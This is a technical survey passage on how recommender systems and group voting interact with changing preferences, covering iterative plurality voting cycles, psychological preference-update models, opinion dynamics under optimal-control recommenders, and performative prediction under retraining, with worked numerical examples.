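In large electorates, this condition almost always holds. If voters' preferences are random draws from a fixed distribution, the probability that one update fails to settle the vote shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of voters, and much faster if two candidates are clearly more popular than the rest. But a group as small as a household of five can never meet the four-vote condition, because the leader and the runner-up would each need at least four votes.

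When the counts are close, the votes may never settle. Weigel and colleagues give an example with six voters that repeats every three rounds:

- The first poll is a tie, with two votes each for A, B and C.
- The supporters of A and B move to C, their shared second choice. At the same moment C's two supporters leave, one for A and one for B. C now has four votes, none of them from its own supporters.
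- C's supporters come back, so all six vote for C.
- The supporters of A and B return to their favourites, which restores the tie.

In another six-voter example, which repeats every four rounds, the lead itself changes hands between A and B.

Larger groups can sustain longer cycles. For every odd number ℓ of at least 3, an election with 3(ℓ + 4) voters and three candidates can produce polls that repeat every ℓ rounds. With ℓ = 5, there are 27 voters. Nine are loyal to C. The other eighteen form nine pairs, each with one supporter of A and one of B, and all eighteen have C as their second choice. The construction ensures that in each round the members of a pair either both vote for their favourites or both vote for C. After three initial updates, the polls are as follows.

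| Round | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 23 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 19 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 23 |

If an odd number of pairs vote for their favourites, every pair switches in the next round, so five pairs voting for their favourites become four, and three become six. If the number is even, the pairs that like C least vote for their favourites in the next round. When the poll first repeats, two of the pairs have exchanged roles, so the individual ballots repeat only every ten rounds (2ℓ in general).

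C wins every time, so a recommender that showed only the winner would look stable, but one that divided playing time in proportion to votes would keep varying C's share between 56 and 85 per cent.

Nobody's preferences change in any of these examples. In the two-step loop, only the recorded votes change. Votes or clicks that swing back and forth are therefore weak evidence that a recommender is changing what people want, at least when people can see how others are voting and adjust to it.

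### Revising all at once, or one at a time

An example with four voters shows how simultaneous revision can cause a cycle. Two of them always vote for A. Voter 3 ranks B over C over A, and voter 4 ranks C over B over A. At first, voter 3 votes for B and voter 4 votes for C, so A leads with two votes to one each. Voter 3 would rather have a tie between A and C than a win for A, so voter 3 switches to C. Voter 4 switches to B for the same reason. Because they switch at the same time, the totals are still 2, 1, 1, so they swap back in the next round and keep swapping forever.

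If voter 3 moved first, a new poll would show A and C tied on two votes each. After seeing it, voter 4 would stay with C, nobody else would gain by moving, and the vote would settle after one change. Weigel and colleagues note that several of their cycles rely on everyone responding at the same time. They leave open whether cycles can also occur in their model when voters revise one at a time.

A simpler model, in which voters change their vote only if this immediately produces a winner they like better, gives a firmer answer. Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2016) prove in *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* that plurality voting always settles if voters change their votes one at a time, in any order, under three conditions: all votes count equally, a fixed order of candidates breaks ties, and anyone who changes their vote switches to the candidate who then wins. With m candidates and n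 voters, this takes at most m²n² changes. The main reason is that when a voter leaves a losing candidate to elect another, the abandoned candidate can never win after that.

The last condition matters because a voter can also make a candidate win without voting for that candidate. Suppose one fixed vote goes to A, and ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. Voter 1 ranks A over B over C, voter 2 ranks C over B over A, and both are voting for B, which wins. If voter 1 switches to C, each candidate has one vote and A wins the tie. Voter 2 then switches to C, which wins with two votes. Voter 1 moves back to B, so A wins the tie again, and voter 2 moves back to B, which returns both votes to where they started. If voter 1 had switched to A instead of C at the start, A would have had two votes and voter 2 could not have changed the result.

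Cycles can also occur when some votes count more than others. Meir and colleagues construct one with three voters whose votes count once, twice and three times. It occurs even though the voters start by voting honestly, change their votes one at a time and always switch to the option that wins as a result. A recommender that gives more weight to its most active members therefore loses the guarantee against cycles.

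Simultaneous revision can also keep a group away from an option that would beat every other head to head. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (Kloeckner, 2020) gives an example under approval voting, where people may vote for as many candidates as they like. After every poll, each voter approves all the candidates they prefer to the leader, and also approves the leader if they prefer the leader to the runner-up. The example has 6,131 voters and four candidates, and A is the candidate who would beat each of the others. Yet the polls can put B first, then D, then C, then B again, with A second every time. More than two thirds of the possible starting polls lead into this cycle.

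Kloeckner proves that such a cycle keeps the same sequence of winners even if some voters don't update after each poll, as long as a large enough share do and the original cycle doesn't depend on how ties are broken. In simulations, cycles with bad outcomes were rare under this voting rule. They were more common when voters never approved the candidates they liked least, appearing in over 15 per cent of cases in some settings. If voters approve a disliked candidate only when the race is close enough, the polls can be chaotic.

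In Kloeckner's sense, people revise simultaneously if they all have the chance to respond before the information is updated, even if they act at different times. A forum that reorders its front page after every vote is close to the one-at-a-time case. If it reorders the page once a night, everyone who votes between updates responds to the same list.

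## Which kinds of preference change produce drift, and which produce oscillation?

Tastes tend to drift when each recommendation strengthens the preference it satisfies, and to oscillate when each one weakens that preference. In the two-step loop, G, the rule for how tastes change, determines which effect occurs. Most versions of G date from before 2025. Newer work mainly adds members who influence each other and analysis of what happens when a recommender optimises against them.

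Many of these models describe a person's taste as a list of numbers, such as one for action and one for romance, and describe each item with the same kind of list. They calculate the person's rating of an item by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If we draw the two lists as arrows, the rating is positive when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, zero at 90 degrees, and negative when the angle is larger.

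### Familiarity, baselines and surprise

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) turned three findings from psychology into update rules. Here, p is a person's taste, p′ is their taste in the next round, v is the item they see, and γ is a speed between 0 and 1.

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more simply because we have come across them often:

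p′ = p + γ(v − p)

After each recommendation, the person's taste moves a fixed fraction γ of the way towards the recommended item, whether or not they liked it. If the recommender keeps repeating one item, the remaining distance is multiplied by 1 − γ each round, so with γ = 0.1 about a third of it is left after ten rounds. In the simulations, a greedy recommender, which always picks the item with the highest predicted rating, also made the taste drift to one item and stay there. A softmax recommender, which picks at random but favours items with high predicted ratings, kept the taste moving around the range of items.

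Curmei and colleagues model one user at a time, but their rule can also be applied to groups. When two members see the same item, v cancels out of the difference between their tastes, so the difference is multiplied by 1 − γ every round, whatever the recommender picks. The tastes of a household that watched everything together would therefore converge, even if they kept changing.

A recommender can also use mere exposure to move people's tastes in a cycle. Curmei and colleagues tested one that offers only items in the direction the user's taste just moved. Their simulated users cycled through the items faster, and the recommender beat ordinary softmax on both average rating and variety. That would be impossible if tastes were fixed, because softmax would then give the most variety for any given average rating. The extra variety came from deliberately changing users' tastes, which the two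 measures don't capture.

Experiments on people support the direction of the effect. In one that Curmei and colleagues review, each extra viewing of a product with particular proportions made those proportions about 0.2 points more attractive on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity. Much of the other research uses meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters for people who can't read them, so it provides little evidence about films.

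Hedonic adaptation is the tendency to return to a baseline, which we can call b:

p′ = p + γ(b − p)

This rule doesn't depend on the recommended item, so on its own it returns the taste to its baseline whatever the recommender does. Combined with mere exposure, it limits drift. If the speeds are 0.1 for exposure and 0.01 for the return, and one item repeats forever, the taste settles ten elevenths of the way from the baseline to the item. The tastes of two members with different baselines then end up one eleventh as far apart as their baselines, and the full difference returns if the recommendations stop.

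In the experiments that Curmei and colleagues cite for this effect, people's happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth second and the end of the first minute, and their happiness with a sticker fell by 4.5 points in three days. These results support the rule only weakly, because people can enjoy something less without returning to an earlier taste. Boredom would explain the results equally well.

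Operant conditioning is the tendency to do more of what turned out well and less of what turned out badly. Curmei and colleagues measure this by surprise, s, which is the arctangent of the current rating minus an average of past ratings. (Their printed formula has the subtraction the other way round, but their explanation requires this order.) The taste then changes as follows:

p′ = p + γ|s|(v − p) after a pleasant surprise

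p′ = p + γ|s|(−v − p) after a disappointment

This rule produces booms and busts. Suppose a greedy recommender finds an item that the person rates above their past average. Their taste moves towards it, its rating rises, and the recommender picks it again. This continues until the average catches up with the rating. A random dip in one rating is then enough to disappoint the person. When their taste is already close to v, a pleasant surprise hardly moves it, but an equally large disappointment moves it far towards the opposite point. The next rating is even lower, and because the average lags behind, the disappointments grow until the person has lost interest in everything. Once their average has fallen far enough, another item is a pleasant surprise and the next boom begins.

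Softmax recommenders often produced milder versions of the same swings. The more strongly they favoured high ratings, the larger and faster the swings became. Expectations based mainly on recent ratings also made the swings faster. Without random noise, the taste might settle at a high rating instead.

Plenty of evidence shows that rewards shape behaviour in rats and shoppers, but Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological study that found these oscillations. They treat the oscillations as a prediction to test on a real recommender, but they did not run that test, so the oscillations may be a fault of the formula.

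### Liking more of what you already like

Under mere exposure, watching together brings people together. It can also drive them apart if they move towards what they like and away from what they dislike, which researchers call biased assimilation. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, take their rule from earlier work on polarisation by Hązła and colleagues. Here p and the item q are arrows of length 1, and η sets the size of the step:

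p′ = p + η(p · q)q, rescaled to length 1

The product p · q is the person's rating of the item. If the rating is positive, the rule adds some of q to the taste, and if it is negative, the rule subtracts some. Repeating one item therefore turns every taste towards q or its opposite, except one that starts at a right angle to q.

For example, two members might have tastes 60° and 120° from the recommended item and 60° from each other. Their ratings of the item would then be 0.5 and −0.5. A large step of η = 1 makes the movement easy to follow.

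| Times they have seen the item | Member 1 | Member 2 | Angle between them | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60° | 120° | 60° | 0.50 and −0.50 |
| 1 | 40.9° | 139.1° | 98.2° | 0.76 and −0.76 |
| 2 | 23.4° | 156.6° | 133.2° | 0.92 and −0.92 |
| 3 | 12.2° | 167.8° | 155.6° | 0.98 and −0.98 |
| In the long run | 0° | 180° | 180° | 1 and −1 |

A smaller η leads to the same end more slowly. Each viewing multiplies the part of the taste that lies along the item by 1 + η and leaves the part at right angles alone, so the tangent of member 1's angle falls by that factor each time. (This is the rate in Dean and Morgenstern's proof. The statement of their result prints a slower one.)

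The two members end up as far apart as possible, but their ratings add up to zero in every row, so anyone who tracked only the total would see no change. Tracking the lowest rating would reveal the harm, because it falls from −0.5 to −1.

An item halfway between the two tastes, at 90°, has the opposite effect. Both members rate it 0.87, and one viewing narrows the angle between their tastes from 60° to 32°. An additive recommender would choose this item if it were available, so whether biased assimilation splits this group depends on which items the recommender can offer.

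Alternating the two items prevents drift in either direction. The item at 0° moves member 1 from 60° to 40.9°, and the item at 90° moves them back to exactly 60°. Member 2 goes to 139.1° and back. A fixed rota replaces permanent polarisation with a small two-evening cycle. Tossing a coin to choose the item would work less well, because a long run of one item would move tastes a long way before the other item moved them back.

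Dean and Morgenstern show that earning high ratings from one such person is almost trivial. The recommender finds any item the person likes a little and repeats it until they love it. Recommending items without changing the person's taste much is harder. Dean and Morgenstern's method for this chooses a random mix of items that keeps one person's taste close to where it started, provided the available content is varied enough. A group recommender would need a mix that does this for all members at once, as the rota does.

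Dean and Morgenstern study the rule mathematically and don't test it on people. Simulation results on shared content are also mixed. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* uses a different model of opinion change, in which people may like, dislike or ignore a video and stop watching when they choose. In its simulations, recommending viral videos to many users reduced polarisation. Populations that started neutral were more likely to polarise, while those that started polarised didn't become more so.

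### When going round is the best plan

Satiation means that enjoyment falls with repeated exposure and recovers with a rest. Unlike the rules above, it doesn't need to change the lasting taste at all. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each item a base rating and a satiation level, s, which starts at 0:

rating = base − λs

s′ = g(s + 1) if the person has just had the item, and s′ = gs if not

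Here λ is how much satiation hurts and g, between 0 and 1, is how slowly it fades. (A bandit problem is one of choosing repeatedly between options whose rewards become known only through trying them. The options here "rebound" when left alone.)

With base ratings of 8, λ = 4 and g = ½, someone who watches the same item every evening rates it 8, then 6, 5 and 4.5, with later ratings approaching 4. If they rotate among three such items, their ratings never fall below about 7.4.

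Liu and colleagues prove that when all the items have the same base, λ and g, the greedy policy, which considers only the current round, cycles through the items in a regular rotation. They also prove that no other policy earns a higher total over any number of rounds, so endless cycling can be optimal.

The theorem is about one person, but it extends to groups whose members watch everything together, and so have the same viewing history, if satiation also fades equally fast for all of them. Their total rating then follows the same formula, with the members' bases and λs each added up. A rotation is best for this total even if the members disagree about every item, as long as the items have equal total bases and tire the group equally.

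If the items differ, the greedy policy can repeat a good one too soon. Suppose item X has a base of 5 and item Y a base of 5.75, with λ = 1 and g = ½, and there are three evenings left. Greedy takes Y twice, for 5.75 and 5.25, and then either item for 5, which makes 16. Taking Y, X and Y earns 5.75, 5 and 5.5, which makes 16.25. Giving up a quarter of a point on the second evening lets Y recover. (A decision-maker who plans ahead can find such sequences.)

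This changes how we should judge the household that alternated between items A and B out of boredom. Once its members were bored with A, staying with A would have earned 34 points over two evenings, compared with 39 for alternating. The alternation is a success by that comparison, and a recommender designed to suppress it would make the household worse off.

The evidence for satiation is fairly good. Liu and colleagues cite research going back to the 1960s in which price, design and promotion didn't fully explain why shoppers kept switching brands. The switching alone can't show whether the shoppers' lasting tastes also changed, as tastes do in Benhabib and Day's model.

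### Members who influence each other

Group members also respond to one another, and this alone can produce a cycle. Boudourides (2026), in *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks*, studies people who revise their rankings after seeing their neighbours' rankings, without a recommender. The Borda count gives three ranked items 2, 1 and 0 points, from best to worst. Each person takes a weighted average of these points across the rankings they pay attention to, then moves towards the ranking this average implies.

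Suppose one partner ranks A over B over C and the other ranks C over B over A. Each scores the options 2, 1 and 0 in order of preference, then averages the two sets of scores, with a weight of 60 per cent on the other's and 40 per cent on their own. The first partner's averages are 0.8 for A, 1 for B and 1.2 for C, so they adopt the second partner's ranking. The second partner simultaneously adopts the first's, and they swap again every evening. If they had averaged numerical ratings and kept the results as ratings, the difference between them would have changed sign each time but shrunk to a fifth of its size, and they would soon have agreed. Converting the averages back into a ranking loses the information that each partner was only slightly persuaded.

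If one partner revised first, they would agree after a single step, much as voters who revise one at a time often stop changing their votes. A recommender that treats both partners alike receives the same pair of rankings every evening, so its output can stay constant while both partners keep changing their minds.

Boudourides proves that cycles can also persist in larger networks, for example when people influence one another in a ring, even if they change their rankings only a little at a time. Two camps with fixed, opposite rankings can also keep other people alternating between them. These results concern particular networks and don't establish how common those networks are.

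Most models that include a recommender use numerical opinions, which settle more easily. Many descend from *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019), which models one reader of a news site. The reader's opinion lies between −1 and 1, and each article's position is either −1 or +1. The reader's next opinion is a weighted average of their original prejudice, their current opinion and the article's position. This combines mere exposure and hedonic adaptation, with the prejudice as the baseline. The reader is more likely to click on articles they agree with, and the site mostly shows articles from the side that has received more clicks.

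The feedback loop makes opinions more extreme. Suppose a reader starts neutral and gives equal weight to prejudice and news. If the site settles on positive articles alone, the reader's opinion drifts to 0.5 and the click rate is 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the site chose positive and negative articles at random. If one article in ten is negative, the opinion is more moderate, averaging 0.4, but the click rate is only 66 per cent.

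### When optimisation stops guaranteeing stability

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, extend this model to many people and many topics. Write x_ik for person i's opinion on topic k. Its rate of change is the sum of four terms:

- Neighbours: Σ_j w_ij(x_jk − x_ik). Each neighbour j pulls the opinion towards their own, with strength w_ij.
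- Anchoring: a_i(b_ik − x_ik). The person's inner belief, b_ik, pulls the opinion back.
- Recommendation: u_ik − x_ik. The opinion moves towards the position u_ik that the system recommends. If the two already match, this term is zero.
- Topic coupling: Σ_h c_kh x_ih − x_ik. Opinions on related topics pull on each other, so someone who changes their mind about one may change it about another.

The first two terms have the best support. Rossi and colleagues cite experiments in which people's opinions were closer after a discussion than before, and the standard model, which combines neighbours' influence with anchoring, has long been studied empirically. The form of the recommendation term is modelled on these social terms.

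Opinions in this model always settle if the recommendations stay constant and the coupling between topics meets a mild condition. A group recommender would have to give every member the same recommendation, u. Because the model is linear, u then cancels out of the differences between equally anchored members, so a shared recommendation can move a group of such members but can't split it, whereas under biased assimilation it can.

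Instability has to come from a recommender that responds to opinions. Mariano and Frasca let it choose u to minimise a cost over an unlimited future. For one person and one topic, the cost at each moment is

Kx² − Nxu + Eu²

N is the reward for engagement, which is high when the recommendation agrees with the opinion. K combines the penalties for extreme opinions and for moving the opinion away from 0, where it would settle without the recommender in this example. E is the penalty for strong recommendations. With several people, there is also a penalty for recommending very different things to neighbours.

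The cost is positive for every non-zero opinion and recommendation exactly when K > N²/(4E). The general version of this condition uses the smallest penalties and the largest engagement reward among all people and topics. If it holds, opinions settle under the optimal policy. If it fails, optimising the cost does not guarantee that they settle.

For example, let a = 1 and the inner belief be 0, so that the opinion changes at the rate u − 2x. With K = 9, N = 6 and E = 1, which just fail the condition, the cost is (u − 3x)². The recommender can keep this at zero by always recommending three times the current opinion. The opinion then changes at the rate x, so it grows exponentially. If K is 8, there is no best policy, because the cost keeps falling as the opinion becomes more extreme. But if the penalty K rises only slightly, from 9 to 9.01, the optimal policy is to recommend almost exactly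 the current opinion, and the opinion then fades towards the inner belief.

The follow-up from July 2026, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, adds a penalty M(u − x)² for recommendations that are far from the current opinion. When the weights are the same for everyone, the condition for one person becomes

4(E + M)(K + M) > (N + 2M)²

With K = 9 and E = 1, an engagement reward of N = 7 would be too high without the new penalty, but it satisfies the condition once M exceeds about 1.1. If N is 10 or more, no value of M satisfies the condition. So penalising mismatch can offset a moderately excessive engagement reward, but not a very large one.

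The paper describes five things that can go wrong when the condition fails, and not all of them make opinions grow without limit. An optimal policy may exist but leave some combination of opinions growing, the cost may have a lower limit that no policy reaches, or a growing opinion may have no effect on the cost. The other two involve constant influences such as inner beliefs. The recommender may be able to correct for these without removing the underlying instability, or no constant correction may exist.

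In most of these cases, the danger is runaway drift rather than a cycle. The model lets opinions and recommendations grow without limit, whereas on a bounded scale the drift would stop at an extreme. The recommender also needs data on everyone's opinions and all the links between them, and De Pasquale and colleagues point out that engineers don't traditionally design recommenders as control problems. The results are best read as a warning about how to choose an objective.

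### Pushing a group too hard

A recommender that wants to move a group may also fail by asking for too much. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, study a system that sends everyone the same constant recommendation u, between 0 and 1, in order to bring their opinions to 1. Each person's next opinion is

x′ = a · (weighted average of neighbours' opinions) + (1 − a) · u · exp(−α(u − x)²)

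The exponential factor is close to 1 when the recommendation is near the person's opinion and close to 0 when it is far away. A higher α makes people accept a narrower range of recommendations.

If α is above 2 and u is below a threshold (0.7835 for α = 4), the only opinion on which the whole group can stably agree is u. When u is above the threshold, there is a second stable agreement much further from the target, and the group's starting point determines which one it reaches. The following results come from solving the equation for a group whose members all start at 0.

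| Recommendation | Where the group settles | Distance from the target of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Raising the recommendation from 0.78 to 0.80 leaves the group almost four times as far from the target. With a recommendation of 0.90, a group whose members all start at the same value above about 0.55 moves up to 0.90, but one that starts at 0.50 falls to 0.05.

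This fall depends on the model's debatable assumption that rejecting a recommendation pulls people's opinions towards 0. If a rejected recommendation had no effect, the group would stay near its starting point or creep upwards. The more cautious conclusion, that a distant recommendation may achieve less than a nearby one, doesn't depend on this assumption.

Grünter and colleagues also show that changing u can't make the model go from these agreements to alternating between two states, although it can still drift to the wrong place.

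The proposed remedy is to tailor each recommendation to the person's current opinion and raise it as that opinion rises. With α = 4, someone at 0 first gets a recommendation of about 0.35, and gets the full 1 only after reaching about 0.88. This brings everyone to the target from any starting point. If the recommender doesn't know α, it should assume the highest plausible value, because overestimating how much people will accept can make the policy fail. A group recommender could use the same gradual approach if its members roughly agreed. However, the recommender sets the target, and the model doesn't account for whether the members want to reach it.

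### People who can refuse

In the models discussed so far, users cannot refuse a recommendation. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), a recommendation directly affects only users who click on it. When a user clicks, their next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their neighbours' opinions and the recommendation. When they don't, the recommendation is left out of the average. After each round, a "reactive" user compares their current opinion with their original one, and if the difference is more than they tolerate, they divide their probability of clicking by a fixed number.

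Mollabagher and Naghizadeh consider one reactive user among people who always click. If constant clicking would take this user beyond their tolerance, their probability of clicking falls to zero in the long run. The recommender then influences them only through their neighbours. Suppose everyone starts at 0, the platform always recommends 1, and the weights are 0.4 for the original opinion, 0.3 for neighbours and 0.3 for the recommendation. People who always click settle at 0.43. The reactive user settles at 0.18 rather than 0 because the recommendations have shifted their neighbours' opinions.

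Mollabagher and Naghizadeh find that refusing to click is better for users who care enough about keeping their original opinion, and worse for users who mainly want to enjoy the content. The platform always prefers users who click.

The fall to zero results partly from the model's assumption that reactive users can lower their probability of clicking but never raise it. A user who started clicking again once their opinion had recovered might oscillate instead, with their opinion drifting while they click and returning while they abstain.

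Real people also vary in how far they follow a recommendation. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), participants used three music recommenders of differing accuracy and rated songs from 1 to 9. The recommendations changed their ratings, which is direct evidence that a recommendation can change a stated preference, but the effect depended on how much they trusted the system. This dependence on trust counts against treating γ or η as a constant, as the rules above do, because a recommender that makes mistakes may lose trust and then cause less drift.

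In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analyse a learning algorithm that treats users' tastes as fixed, although they move towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions, the algorithm still learns the tastes correctly. But the more it relies on what it has already learned instead of trying other items, the more it can polarise users.

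## When does a recommender that retrains on its own effects settle down?

Recommenders usually cope with changing tastes by retraining. The system fits a model to recent ratings or clicks, uses it for a while, fits another to the new data, and repeats. If the recommendations change the data, each new model responds to the effects of the last one, and it isn't obvious that the models ever settle down.

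*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave the problem its standard form. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is about. For example, if a site predicts that people will watch a video and so displays it prominently, more people watch it. A traffic forecast can instead make itself wrong, because drivers crowd onto a road that an app predicts will be empty.

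*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would invalidate themselves. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to it. If forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, a continuous curve of outcomes against forecasts must meet the diagonal where the two are equal. This doesn't show that retraining will find that point.

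### How strongly may the data respond?

Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the data that people produce while the model is in use. A loss function measures how badly the model fits the data. Retraining then means

θ(t+1) = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t))

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single fixed point if

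ε < γ/s

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. Changing the parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most ε units.
- γ is the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values.
- s is the most that a one-unit shift in the data can change the slope of the loss. (The paper writes β for this, but β has another meaning below.)

In words, the data must change little enough in response to the model, relative to the curvature of the loss. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most ρ = εs/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten retrainings remove 99.9 per cent of the distance. If it is 0.95, they remove only 40 per cent. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in practice people stop retraining once the updates are small enough. A slow loop may therefore look settled when it is still some distance from the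 fixed point.

If the loss has no curvature, even the weakest response to the model can cause a cycle. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is θy, and the outcome is y = εθ for some positive ε. The loss is a straight line in θ, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. A positive θ makes y positive, so the next θ is −1. That makes y negative, so the θ after that is 1, and the model keeps alternating between −1 and 1 however small ε is.

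The group's response to predictions must also be continuous. Suppose everyone in a group wants a film if the system predicts that less than half of them will, and nobody wants it otherwise. No prediction then matches the share of the group that ends up wanting the film, and a model retrained on the latest round alternates between predicting that everyone will want it and that nobody will. The household that alternated between A and B out of boredom has the same problem.

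As with von Weizsäcker's theorem, the need for continuity is a serious limitation when a group chooses films. A tiny change in a predicted total can replace one film with another, making the data jump even if tastes change gradually. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice", citing examples from medicine, education and online search. Adjustable random choice would again smooth out the jumps, but the data could still respond too strongly to changes in the model.

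Data that the model cannot affect make convergence easier. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) shows that if at least a fraction a of the data in every round is unaffected by the model, the condition loosens to ε < γ/((1 − a)s). A forum where half the votes come from people who never look at the front page could therefore converge even if everyone else responded up to twice as strongly as the original condition allows. If those people's tastes drift for other reasons, the fixed point moves and retraining follows it. The total extra loss depends on how far the fixed point moves, so retraining works well under slow drift and badly under rapid swings.

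### Stable models and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data people generate in response to it, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is tested on the data people would generate in response to it.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, which we can adapt to films. A system predicts the chance that a household will finish a film. When it predicts 50 per cent, the household finishes 70 per cent of thrillers and 30 per cent of comedies. Each percentage point above or below 50 in the prediction moves the real chance by a fifth of a point in the same direction. The model has one parameter, which is the amount it adds to its prediction for thrillers and subtracts from its prediction for comedies.

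| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of finishing a thriller | 75% | 83% |
| Actual chance | 75% | 77% |
| Average squared error | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The stable model is exactly right about thrillers. The optimal model is overconfident, but its average error is lower because its exaggerated predictions make the household's behaviour more one-sided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Steering gains little when people respond weakly to predictions, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal models are then close together.

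We can check whether a model is stable using only the data it has produced, by fitting a new model to those data and seeing whether the new one does better. To check whether it is optimal, we would have to know how people would respond to models that nobody has tried. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since nothing in its data contradicts it.

### What happens when the influence is strong?

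Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works out where retraining leads in a simple model that allows strong influence. Let f(t) be a video's predicted watch time in round t, in minutes above or below some baseline. The actual watch time is on average

αf∗ + βf(t)

Here f∗ is a part of the outcome that the model cannot change, such as the quality of the video, and α is its strength. Hardt calls f∗ a stable signal. β is how much the prediction moves the outcome, and it is positive for self-fulfilling predictions and negative for self-defeating ones.

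Retraining picks the prediction a that minimises the average of (a − y)² + δa², where y is the watch time. The second term is a penalty on large predictions, known as regularisation, and the designer chooses its strength, δ. If m is the average watch time, the minimum is where (a − m) + δa = 0, so a = m/(1 + δ). Substituting the average above gives

f(t+1) = (αf∗ + βf(t))/(1 + δ)

The fixed point is αf∗/(1 + δ − β), and each round multiplies the distance from it by β/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore settles from any starting point if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. In the table, α and f∗ are both 1 and the first prediction is 0.

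| Round | β = 0.5, δ = 0 | β = −0.5, δ = 0 | β = −1, δ = 0 | β = 1.5, δ = 0 | β = 1.5, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 4.75 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 0.63 | 0 | 8.13 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 0.69 | 1 | 13.19 | 1.53 |
| Later | settles at 2 | settles at 0.67 | repeats every two rounds | runs away | settles at 2 |

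With β = 0.5, the system settles after doubling the effect of quality. With β = −0.5, it overshoots by less each time. With β = −1, it overshoots by the same amount each time, so it never settles unless it starts at 0.5. With β = 1.5, each rise in the prediction increases watch time by an even larger amount.

Setting δ to 1 halves every prediction, which is enough to make the runaway case settle. It would also end the two-round cycle at β = −1, which would settle at 0.33. The penalty acts as a damper, in this example by adding curvature to the loss, so the older condition would give the same threshold.

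Damping helps the model settle but makes it less accurate. The model settles on predicting 2 minutes above the baseline while people watch for 4, and further retraining won't correct this. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that extra regularisation can eliminate the meaningful fixed points.

Hardt's main addition to the earlier theory is that, with damping, the settled predictions are proportional to f∗, so they rank the videos by the stable signal even if they get the amounts wrong. Suppose video A has a signal of 1 and video B has 0.5, but the system starts with predictions of 0 for A and 10 for B. With β = 1.5 and δ = 1, A overtakes B in the ninth round. Hardt also shows that if only the ranking matters, rescaling all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round works too, for any positive β and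 almost any starting point.

Engineers can also use the recursion to measure β when δ = 0, by dividing one update by the one before it. In the β = 0.5 column, the first two updates are 1 and 0.5, which gives β = 0.5, so they could jump straight to the fixed point at 2. They should be careful when β is above 1, though. With β = 1.5, the undamped loop has a fixed point at −2f∗, where the predictions come true but the best videos have the lowest predictions.

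### What the stable signal has to be like

The result holds only if α is above 0. If α is 0, tastes have no part that is independent of the system, and the recursion becomes f(t+1) = βf(t)/(1 + δ). The predictions may then fade to 0, grow without limit, or stay where they started, and in none of these cases do they show what anybody likes. The baseline in hedonic adaptation would count as a stable signal, but mere exposure alone would leave no such signal in the long run.

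Hardt concludes that if clicks are 90 per cent due to an item's position and 10 per cent due to its quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality. This holds in the model, but with β = 0.9 it takes 22 rounds to remove nine tenths of the initial error. The conclusion also depends on position having the same effect on every item. Suppose film A has a signal of 1 and doesn't benefit from promotion, while film B has a signal of 0.6 and a β of 0.5. Without a penalty, A settles at 1 and B at 1.2, so the worse film ranks first. Hardt derives the formula for unequal effects and notes that the result may not follow the signal, so the claim about quality is safest when effects are similar.

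Two further assumptions matter for groups. The first is that every item keeps appearing at least occasionally. A household recommender that always shows the top film fails this condition, because it collects no new data on the others. The second is that there is a stable signal, meaning one that the model doesn't change. This signal need not be quality, since the pull of a sensational title might be just as independent of the system.

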